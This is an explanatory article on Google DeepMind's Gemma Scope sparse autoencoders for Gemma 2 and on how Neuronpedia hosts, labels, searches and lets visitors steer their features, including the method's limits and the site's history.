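# Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia: public browsing, labelling and steering of features in Google's Gemma models

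## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did Gemma Scope release?

Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that Google DeepMind trained on the internal activity of its Gemma 2 language models and released publicly on 31 July 2024. Each one rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of "features", many of which seem to match something a person can name, such as idioms or the names of species. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up these features, read a machine-written label for each, and strengthen one to see how the model's writing changes. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

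### Tokens, layers and activations

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. In the 2B model, each vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

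An activation is the vector at one place in the model for one token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 activations at layer 20, each with 2,304 unlabelled numbers.

Interpreting a model one neuron (one unit of the network) at a time often didn't work, though early interpretability researchers hoped it would. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says that some neurons do respond to a single concept, but that these seemed rare in large language models. It also popularised the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons.

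That explanation, superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent several. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with the problem of storing three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue can be drawn as three arrows on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. Each colour has its own direction, but a reading along either axis of the page mixes several colours. The scheme works as long as colours mostly appear one at a time. If red and green are both present, their arrows add up to one pointing directly away from blue, and the record becomes ambiguous. This is the reason for the two conditions in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that few features are active at once and that there is some tolerance for interference.

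On this view, a concept is a direction in the space of activations, and each activation is a sum of a few such directions. Google DeepMind's launch post, *Gemma Scope* (2024), illustrates why only a few are involved. A model will use the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a text on omelettes, but it probably won't use relativity for omelettes. Nobody has a list of these directions, so they have to be found.

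### The encoder, the threshold and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions by trial and error. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Gemma Scope applies the same idea to much larger models. The network has two halves. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define them in matrix form. Written out for feature number $i$, their definitions come to

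$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i, \qquad f_i = z_i \ \text{when}\ z_i > \theta_i,\ \text{else}\ 0, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The first half, the encoder, computes a score $z_i$ for every feature in the dictionary by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adding a constant, the bias $b_i$. A function called JumpReLU then compares each score with that feature's own threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The resulting values $f_i$ make up the list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each $f_i$ by that feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, then adds the results and a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$. The sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ should be close to the original $\mathbf{x}$.

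In a made-up example, an activation has three entries, (2, 0.5, 1), and the dictionary has two features, each with a threshold of 1.

- Feature A has encoder weights (1, 0, 1) and bias −0.5. Its score is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, which passes, so A fires at 2.5.
- Feature B has encoder weights (0, 1, 0.5) and bias −0.3. Its score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which falls short, so B stays at zero.

If A's decoder direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the constant vector is zero, the reconstruction is 2.5 times that direction, or (2, 0, 1.5). It differs from the original by 0.5 in both the second and third entries.

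The threshold helps prevent false alarms. Earlier autoencoders used a plain ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and lets every positive score through, so B would have fired at 0.7, perhaps only because it overlaps with some other direction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that lowering the bias can remove such false alarms under ReLU, but it also reduces the correct scores. Lowering B's bias by 0.7 removes the false alarm, but on a token where B should score 3, it now scores 2.3. JumpReLU avoids this by separating the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of how strong it is.

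### What training rewards

Training adjusts all the weights, biases and thresholds to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of features that fired, multiplied by $\lambda$. The average of that number over many tokens is the L0 of the autoencoder. In the example, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and with $\lambda$ at 0.3 the loss is 0.8. If B had also fired, at 0.7 with decoder direction (0, 1, 0), the squared error would drop to 0.29, but the second term would rise to 0.6, for a loss of 0.89. The loss is therefore lower without B, even though the reconstruction is worse.

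Older designs charged for the total strength of the firing features (an L1 penalty) instead of their number. That is easier to train but pushes every strength downward, an effect known as shrinkage. The count has an awkward property of its own: it doesn't change when a threshold moves by a hair, so ordinary training, which follows the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss *averaged* over activations does have one:

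$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of feature $i$'s scores at its threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction error grows when the threshold rises past such a score. Training raises the threshold if this growth is on average smaller than $\lambda$ and lowers it if the growth is larger. It estimates the slope from scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

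Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on Gemma 2 9B against Gated and TopK autoencoders, which also screen out weak scores. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated and as well as or slightly better than TopK, and human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. The researchers call this a "mild improvement". The phrase "significantly reducing error" in the launch post refers to a comparison with the original ReLU design. One known drawback is that a few JumpReLU features fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a 131,000-feature dictionary, or fewer than 80 features.

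The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find. Its features are whatever directions made the loss small, and people or other models have to interpret them afterwards.

### What Google DeepMind released

Before Gemma Scope, work of this kind mostly covered tiny models or a single layer of a larger one, and several larger efforts used proprietary models that outsiders could not study. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They covered three layers of the 27B model. "Width" in the table is the number of features in a dictionary.

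| Model | Where | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | all three sites, every layer | 16k, 65k |
| | residual stream, layer 12 | 32k, 131k, 262k, 524k |
| | residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 1M |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | all three sites, every layer | 16k, 131k |
| | residual stream, layer 20 | 32k, 65k, 262k, 524k |
| | residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 1M |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 131k |
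| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16k, 131k |

The full-coverage rows contain 156 autoencoders for the 2B model and 252 for the 9B, nearly all of the "more than 400" in the main release. Each combination comes in several versions with different values of $\lambda$, which bring the total above 2,000. The main set has more than 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues say many of them likely overlap. They also released one set of transcoders for the 2B model. Transcoders are related networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

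The team trained each 16k dictionary on 4 billion tokens, each 1M dictionary on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion, all from text like that used to pretrain the first Gemma models. The whole project used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, which Google DeepMind also puts at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly the size of a million copies of English Wikipedia. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than rerunning the model to regenerate them. The weights are free to download under a CC-BY-4.0 licence. Google has since released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, for the Gemma 3 models.

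For the launch, Neuronpedia built an interactive demo that uses just one of these autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the landing page for the files, identifies it as the one for the Gemma 2 2B residual stream at layer 20, with a width of 16k and an average L0 of 71. Google DeepMind numbers layers from zero, so this is the 21st of 26. The dictionary has 16,384 features, about seven for every entry in the activation vector, and about 71 of them (0.43%) fire on a typical token. Feature 11501 fires on the names of species and genera. Neuronpedia gives its frequency as 0.682% of tokens, so it fires somewhat more often than the average feature.

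In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found many related to programming and code. They attributed this to the training data, and a sparse autoencoder's features do reflect the text it was trained on as well as the model.

### What the reconstruction misses

The features never add up exactly to the original activation. The difference is the reconstruction error. Neuronpedia has pages only for features, so people browsing it can't see what is in the error.

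Neuronpedia publishes measurements for an autoencoder similar to the demo's, with the same model and width but at layer 12 and with an L0 of about 80. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, this autoencoder's features explain 75% of the variance in the activations. When the testers replaced the model's real activations with the reconstructions, its prediction loss rose only from 2.94 to 3.05, compared with 12.44 when they removed the activations altogether. This means the model gives the correct next token about a tenth less probability on average. The reconstructions therefore keep most of what the model needs for ordinary prediction, but an average over all tokens can hide the loss of something rare, which is often what people are looking for.

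Making the autoencoder wider seems to remove only part of the remaining error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector in Gemma Scope autoencoders. That half may include directions that a wide enough autoencoder would capture. In the middle layers of both the 2B and 9B models, the other half stayed roughly constant as width grew, provided L0 was held fixed. Wider autoencoders also mostly had trouble reconstructing the same passages as narrow ones.

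Errors also vary with the kind of text. Across subsets of the Pile, a large public text collection, Lieberum and colleagues found the least damage to predictions on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Gemma Scope is therefore probably less accurate for someone browsing for concepts in Finnish, for example.

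### Feature splitting

The width of a dictionary also changes what counts as one feature. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. This effect, called feature splitting, occurs in Gemma Scope even at the smallest width. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a "starts with L" feature in a 16k dictionary at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and found two, number 7112 for lowercase and 7657 for uppercase.

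A split like that is harmless if one finds both halves. Chanin and colleagues also describe a worse variant, called absorption. In a layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 looks like a clean detector for words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes a small "starts with S" component. Firing both features would add $2\lambda$ to the loss, while firing one adds only $\lambda$, so training favours folding the general concept into the specific one whenever the specific one always implies it. A visitor who saw only the S-words on which 6510 fires would not know that it misses others.

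The same pressure can combine unrelated concepts into one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent the objects with six features, two of which are active for each object. A large one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one feature is active for each object. The researchers found a similar case in a real GPT-2 dictionary, where a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using eight GPT-2 autoencoders and two from Gemma Scope (16k and 32k). Some of the larger dictionary's features were finer versions of those in the smaller one, and others held information the smaller one lacked.

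They conclude that no width is the right one and that researchers should pick whatever suits the task. The dictionary is not unique even at a fixed width, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates. A failed search of the demo's 16,384 features is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. The concept may be in the model but missing from this dictionary, or it may be split across several of the dictionary's features.

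### No agreed measure of quality

Lieberum and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an autoencoder or its features. They hoped others would take up several open problems, including whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model at all. They call a dictionary entry a "latent" rather than a "feature", to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from what the language model may actually represent. The launch post and Neuronpedia both use "feature", which is friendlier but blurs that distinction.

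*SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, scores Gemma Scope dictionaries on several tests, and the results conflict. Scores for sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to classify a text, are better at later layers. Scores for unlearning, which checks whether suppressing features can remove a body of knowledge, are near zero at layer 19 of the 2B model, regardless of dictionary width.

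Gemma Scope is no longer the best available option for Gemma 2 2B on some of these tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-pass encoder with a procedure that revises its feature scores over several steps, so that overlapping features compete to explain the same activation. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 features, this method matched Gemma Scope on sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. It also kept improving as the number of features grew, while the older designs largely levelled off.

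## How did Neuronpedia come to host these dictionaries?

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, about a year before Gemma Scope was released. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, rather than for sparse autoencoders. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), it drew on code and data from OpenAI, whose researchers had used GPT-4 to explain neurons, and on Neuroscope, a similar collection by the researcher Neel Nanda.

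### From a game to a research site

The early idea was that people could explain neurons better than GPT-4. Lin built a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players looked at text that made a neuron fire and proposed what the neuron was responding to. A language model scored each proposal. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's count half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use the explanations to train a model that could explain neurons accurately.

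A player could beat GPT-4 in the game by describing a few snippets well, without being right about the neuron in general. Lin explained on Neuronpedia's page at Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, that the scorer simulated the neuron from the explanation and compared the result with the neuron's top known examples. The game didn't rescore old explanations when somebody found a stronger example.

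Lin came to think that the game addressed only a small part of one research question. In early 2024 he closed it and, with the independent researcher Joseph Bloom, refocused the site on sparse autoencoders. Bloom had trained a set of them on GPT-2 Small, and the two put about 295,000 of the features online. They were inspired by the shared databases where biologists look up genes and proteins. In March 2024 the site opened an API, which lets other people's programs fetch its data. Neuronpedia calls it the world's first interpretability API.

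### Who did what for the July 2024 launch

Google DeepMind trained the autoencoders and put their weights in nine repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also released a tutorial and Mishax, a software tool for accessing Gemma's internal activations. The weight files define each feature but contain no labels or example texts. To produce those, someone has to run a large body of text through Gemma and the autoencoder, store the snippets on which each feature fires, and prompt another language model to describe what the snippets have in common.

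Lieberum and colleagues thank Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges, who was then also at Neuronpedia, for the interactive demo, research tools such as the feature dashboards, and help with teaching materials. The demo, Neuronpedia's *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), uses Gemma 2 2B to introduce beginners to the subject and was still online in 2026.

### Which dictionaries have pages and labels

Neuronpedia names each hosted dictionary by its model, layer, release, site and width. For example, *gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-mlp-65k* is the 65k dictionary for the MLP output at layer 2 of the 2B model. The name doesn't include sparsity, although Google DeepMind trained most dictionaries at several sparsity levels. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* contains five versions of the 65k residual-stream dictionary at layer 16, with average L0s of 21, 38, 69, 128 and 244.

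Each of these names leads to only one version. The layer 2 example above uses a file with an L0 of 134. For the 9B model, the entry *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* uses a file with an L0 of 100, and *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* uses one with an L0 of 41. SAELens, a software library that Neuronpedia relies on heavily, defaults to the version with an L0 closest to 100, and Neuronpedia's choices look roughly consistent with that rule. The 27B entries, such as *gemma-2-27b · 10-gemmascope-res-131k*, list only a layer and a width, so a visitor can't tell from the name which version is on display.

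Even if Neuronpedia had entries for all 400 or so dictionaries in the main release, about four in five of Gemma Scope's 2,000-odd files would exist only as weights.

A feature can also have a page but no label. In March 2025 the site held more than 60 million features and similar items but only a little over 50 million explanations, which suggests that millions had none. The 27B model seems to have got its labels late. A November 2025 Neuronpedia newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, has an item headed "Gemma Scope Auto-Interp Refresh + 27B". Feature 8176 at layer 34 of the 27B model has the label "percentage notation", which Neuronpedia credits to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a model newer than Gemma Scope. The page for feature 131029 at layer 22 has only the line "No Explanations Found" and a button for generating one.

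The refresh didn't replace every label. In 2026, feature 2526 at layer 5 of the 2B model still had the label "names of characters and their relationships in a narrative context", written by the older gpt-4o-mini. Two labels on the site may therefore differ because different models wrote them, a year or more apart.

Researchers who sample labelled Gemma Scope features draw mostly from dictionaries of middling sparsity, trained on the 2B and 9B base models. They can't tell from that sample whether a sparser dictionary for the same layer would have had clearer features. Before late 2025, they probably couldn't have covered the 27B model either, unless they wrote their own labels.

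The focus on base models is less of a problem. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from the base-model dictionaries. The damage to its predictions was almost as small as with dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base-model dictionaries had higher reconstruction error, however, and the researchers suspect that they miss some features specific to chat.

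### Money, open code and exports

Neuronpedia nearly didn't have the money to host these dictionaries. Its early grants included $2,500 from Austin Chen, given through Manifund as retroactive payment for a working website. Chen estimated the market cost of the work at $10,000 to $20,000. By 9 February 2024 the grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills himself, writing all the code and working more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. GPT-2 Small can more or less run on an ordinary processor, but larger models need expensive GPUs. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for AI safety work, then provided funding. Google DeepMind launched Gemma Scope less than six months after the grants ran out.

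Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have since joined Neuronpedia's supporters. Several of the releases that the site now features most prominently come from Anthropic. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, also maintains SAELens. Another organisation, Ashgro, hosts the project, according to Neuronpedia's *Decode*, a donation page.

On 31 March 2025 Lin published the site's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. The team had put most other major changes on hold for the previous two months. Lin also released more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models and over three billion stored activations. Researchers can now run a private copy of Neuronpedia, load a new dictionary into it and get the same search, pages and steering as on the public site. They can make pages this way for the Gemma Scope dictionaries that the public site doesn't host, but they have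 to supply the computing. Lin said at the time that the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented or structured for others to use.

People who want only the data for one dictionary can get it more easily as an export. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete downloads for some autoencoders and most others by email, usually within 48 hours. This is partly to stop people from "hammering our server" with requests for one feature at a time. An export is also useful for studying labels because it preserves them as they stood on one date, even if the site later refreshes them.

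### Gemma Scope 2

Google released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, nearly five times as much as for the first release. By then, the interpretability team had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, but it hoped others would still find the new set useful.

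Coverage is much more even than before. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release that covers every layer of all ten models, with dictionaries of 16k and 262k features at two sparsity levels. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million features. In training, the team added a penalty on how often a feature fires, which prevented the very frequent features that JumpReLU tends to produce. The team also used Matryoshka training, which makes smaller parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. This helps to reduce absorption, the fault that kept a "starts with S" feature from firing on "short".

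The dictionary weights were ready before Neuronpedia had finished the pages for them. According to a notice on Google's demo page for the release, Neuronpedia expected to finish uploading data and generating labels by 26 January 2026. On 28 January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that some models were still unfinished, and moved the date to 14 February. The site already had pages for more than 64 million features across the ten models.

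Those 64 million features can't be the whole release. The four standard dictionaries for one site at one layer add up to about 557,000 features, so 64 million would cover one site at about 115 layers. The two versions of the 27B model alone have 124 layers between them. Anyone using Gemma Scope 2 through its labels is therefore again working with only some of its features.

The team recommends the 262k dictionaries with medium sparsity (an L0 of 30 to 60) to most people who want features connected to a particular behaviour. At least some of the hosted pages use these dictionaries, including the page for feature 42025 at layer 31 of the 27B chat model. Neuronpedia labels this feature "short codes or tags". Its examples come from about 122 million tokens of chat transcripts, whereas those on the Gemma 2 27B pages come from about 3 million tokens of the Pile. A feature that fires once in a million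 tokens would have about three examples in the smaller collection and over a hundred in the larger.

### The site in late 2026

Gemma Scope is now one of dozens of releases on Neuronpedia. The site lists it under *gemma-2-2b* with three later sets from other researchers, so a search across that model can return features that Google DeepMind had no part in producing. The site also hosts dictionaries for newer models, including Gemma 4 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

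Much of the recent work isn't about autoencoder features. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists tools including circuit tracing, which maps the steps inside a model as it writes, and Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate activations directly into English. Visitors can also look up more than 36,000 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and 8.6 million neurons with explanations from outside researchers. Neuron explanations are, in a way, where Lin started. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, was still announcing new tools in October 2026.

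### Goodfire's deprecated browser

In September 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire opened a rival to Neuronpedia, a public chat interface for Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models. Goodfire's post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that Claude wrote the feature labels and that users could strengthen or block the features that had contributed most to a reply. Goodfire later added a feature map and an API for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. In February 2026 it marked the demo interface and the API as deprecated, in notices on that post and on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

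Goodfire had already given away most of what survived. In January 2025 the company released its autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, as Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia put the 70B dictionary online with pages and labels in November 2025, three months before the notices. But the dictionary behind the original Llama 3 8B demo isn't among the six models that Goodfire lists for download on Hugging Face.

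Gemma Scope is better protected because, if Neuronpedia shut down, Google's weights would still be on Hugging Face, and anyone with a copy of the public data could rebuild many of the pages with the open code. But links from published papers to feature pages would stop working, and so would any program that called the API. Somebody would also have to pay for servers before visitors could again test a feature on their own text or steer with it.

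## What does a feature page show, and how do you find the right feature?

Each feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, with a label, example texts, a few statistics and a box for trying the feature on new text. People usually find a page by searching for words that match its label or by entering a text that makes the feature fire. Feature 6548 at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B has a fairly ordinary page, and its subject, density, is easy to check.

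### Identifier and settings

A feature's identifier consists of the model (here *gemma-2-2b*), the "source", which is Neuronpedia's word for one dictionary (*16-gemmascope-res-16k*), and the index (6548). The index is only a position in the dictionary, so features 6547 and 6549 need not be related to density, and feature 6548 at layer 17 is a different feature.

Neuronpedia also lists the settings used to produce the page. This version of the dictionary has an average L0 of 78. The example texts come from 36,864 passages of the Pile, about 4.7 million tokens in total. Each passage is 128 tokens long, or roughly 100 words of English, so the examples can't show a feature reacting to something several paragraphs back. The architecture is listed as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so the second entry is probably a leftover default.

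### Labels, votes and comments

The page shows three labels for feature 6548, each written by a different language model from texts on which the feature fires. GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to density in various contexts", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "density", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "density of things". Their agreement is mildly reassuring, though all three could have made the same mistake.

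It is also far from universal. The same three models describe another feature in the same dictionary in different ways, one as individuals or characters in narratives, one as capitalized letters, and one as "names or identifiers". These could all be attempts to describe one pattern, since characters have names and names have capitals, but only the description about capitalized letters would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "Monday".

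Visitors can vote for a label, write their own or ask another model for a new one. Some labels have a score out of 100, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages that uses a GPT-2 feature as its example. Visitors can also comment on a feature, bookmark it with a star, or put it on a list with a description. Under Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site may publicly credit visitors' votes and labels to their usernames, and researchers may receive contributed labels in data exports.

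Feature 6548 has no comments and is on no lists. The same is probably true of most features, since the site has tens of millions of them, so the lack of objections to a label doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

### Top-activating examples

The examples are the best evidence on the page about when a feature fires. To collect them, Neuronpedia runs the Pile passages through Gemma, computes the feature's activation on every token and keeps the passages where that activation is highest. The page shades each token by how strongly the feature fired on it.

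A shaded token marks the point at which the model had enough information for the feature to fire, and the cause may lie earlier in the sentence. For example, in its picture of a feature for idioms, Google DeepMind (2024) shaded "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "hot" in "hot cakes". Gemma reads from left to right, so its activation at "hot" contains no information about "cakes". The feature must have fired because of the words before "hot", perhaps "selling like".

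### How often the feature fires

The page gives the share of tokens on which the feature fires, under the heading "Activations Density". ("Density" here is unrelated to the feature's subject.) For feature 6548, this is 0.384%, or about 18,000 of the 4.7 million tokens. The average for this dictionary is 0.48%, based on 78 of its 16,384 features firing on a typical token, so feature 6548 fires slightly less often than average.

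If a feature fires on a high percentage of tokens, its labels may not explain what it does. Feature 2878 in the layer 20 dictionary used for the launch demo fires on 2.132% of tokens, about five times the average for that dictionary. Neuronpedia labels it "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". The feature may well have a precise function in the model, but these labels don't identify it.

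### Promoted and suppressed tokens

Two more lists, "Positive Logits" and "Negative Logits", concern what the feature does to the model's output. A logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Gemma has an output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the number beside a token on the page is essentially

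$$\ell_{i,t} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. A positive number means that the feature pushes the model towards that token when it fires, and a negative number means that it pushes away. No example text enters the calculation, so these lists are a partly independent check on the label.

For feature 6548, the top promoted tokens are " densities" and " density" at 0.84, "packs" at 0.83 and "Denny" at 0.82, followed by several more forms of "density" and "pack". "Packs" may be there because of packing density. "Denny" is probably unrelated and may be there only because it starts with the same letters as "density". The suppressed tokens, which include " reaper", " Copernicus", "Pipes" and " Meksiku", have no obvious theme, yet some reach −0.68. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a few will score high or low against almost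 any direction by chance, so a run of related words is better evidence of what a feature represents than the size of any one score.

The calculation also skips the layers between the feature and the output. Gemma 2 2B has nine more layers after layer 16, and any of them may use the density feature to produce some other effect. Even features near the start of the model can have very tidy lists. The top four tokens for one layer 1 feature on Neuronpedia are all forms of "density", led by " density" itself at 1.08, although 24 layers still separate the feature from the output. A feature that early may do little more than record which word the model has just read.

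Feature 2878, which fires often, promotes " and", " to", " for", " has" and other common words. These tokens give almost no help in choosing between its three labels.

### The test box and similar features

Visitors can type their own text into the test box. The site runs it through Gemma and the autoencoder and shows the feature's activation on each token. This is the only part of the page where visitors can test the feature on text that Neuronpedia didn't choose. A control next to the box lets them steer the model with the feature.

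The page can also list the features in the same dictionary with the most similar decoder directions. Similarity here is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The list is useful when training has split a concept into several features, because the others may appear in it. However, the list compares what features add to the model's activations, and two features that add similar vectors can fire on different texts.

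### Getting the same data by program

Inserting "api/feature" into a feature page's address returns the page's contents as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Neuronpedia also provides a Python library that can fetch a feature's labels and examples given the three parts of its identifier. Some requests, such as bookmarking a feature or uploading a new vector, need a free key.

Other requests run the model. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* lists one that takes a text and returns a single feature's activations, which the test box needs. Another returns the most active features across a set of dictionaries, and a third returns the most active features at each token for one dictionary. Each of these has a version that accepts many texts at once. Another request returns a feature's raw vector for use elsewhere.

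### Searching the labels

Label search compares the visitor's query with the text of the labels. In 2026 Neuronpedia offered this over more than 50 million features and vectors, ranked by "semantic similarity", meaning closeness in meaning. Searches of this kind normally work in three steps:

1. A text-embedding model, separate from Gemma, converts every label into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
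2. It converts the query in the same way.
3. The site ranks the labels by how close their vectors are to the query's.

A search for "compactness" can therefore find a label that contains "density" but not "compactness". Visitors can search a whole release, one model or a single dictionary.

None of this involves running Gemma. A feature with a wrong label will turn up for the wrong queries and be missing from the right ones, and the results won't show that the label is wrong. Vague labels cause a similar problem. Someone looking for fictional characters might find the layer 16 feature through its "characters in narratives" label, but probably not through "names or identifiers".

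A feature without a label can't appear in a search of labels. One such feature in Gemma Scope 2 still had a list of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia, but a visitor would have needed the feature's number, or a different kind of search, to find it.

The same limits apply to the feature map by Hussein and colleagues, who invite readers to search it "to see if a given feature is present in Gemma Scope". A failed search may mean only that no label matched the search term.

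### Searching by running text

The second kind of search, which Neuronpedia calls "Search via Inference", finds features by their activations on the visitor's text, so it doesn't need labels. The site splits the text into tokens, runs it through the model and passes the model's activations through the encoder of each selected dictionary. Then it ranks the features that fired. By default, the feature with the highest activation on any single token comes first.

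Neuronpedia demonstrates this on GPT-2 Small with a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The sentence also mentions Pip, London, wealth and class, and features for those can rank above features for the title. To focus on the title, the visitor clicks on its tokens and reloads the search. The site then adds up each feature's activations over just those tokens and sorts the features by the total. The first result is now a feature that fires on "Great". Ticking the boxes for layers 2 and 4 restricts the list to those layers.

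The feature in that first result responds to the word "Great", so somebody looking for a feature about the novel would have to read further down the list.

Ranking by raw strength is a problem more generally because features don't share a common scale. An activation of 20 may be near the maximum for one feature and unremarkable for another. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow longer in later layers, so a search over the whole model probably favours late features. Filtering by layer at least removes the difference between layers.

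In April 2025 the site added a search variant, "TopK Search By Token", which lists the strongest features at each token (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*). Hovering over a token shows its features, and hovering over a feature shows where it fired. By default, the features that fired on the most tokens come first, but visitors can also sort by highest activation or general firing frequency. The search covers only one dictionary at a time, so a visitor can't search every layer of Gemma Scope at once.

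Sorting by number of tokens ranks features higher if they fire often, whatever the subject of the text. At its usual rate, feature 2878 would fire on about 11 tokens of a 500-token text, while an average feature in its dictionary would fire on about two. Activations on the special token that marks the beginning of every text can also be so high, Lin wrote, that they "drown out other results". The site therefore has a button that hides this token and a slider that hides any feature above a chosen firing frequency; a limit of 1%, for example, would hide feature 2878.

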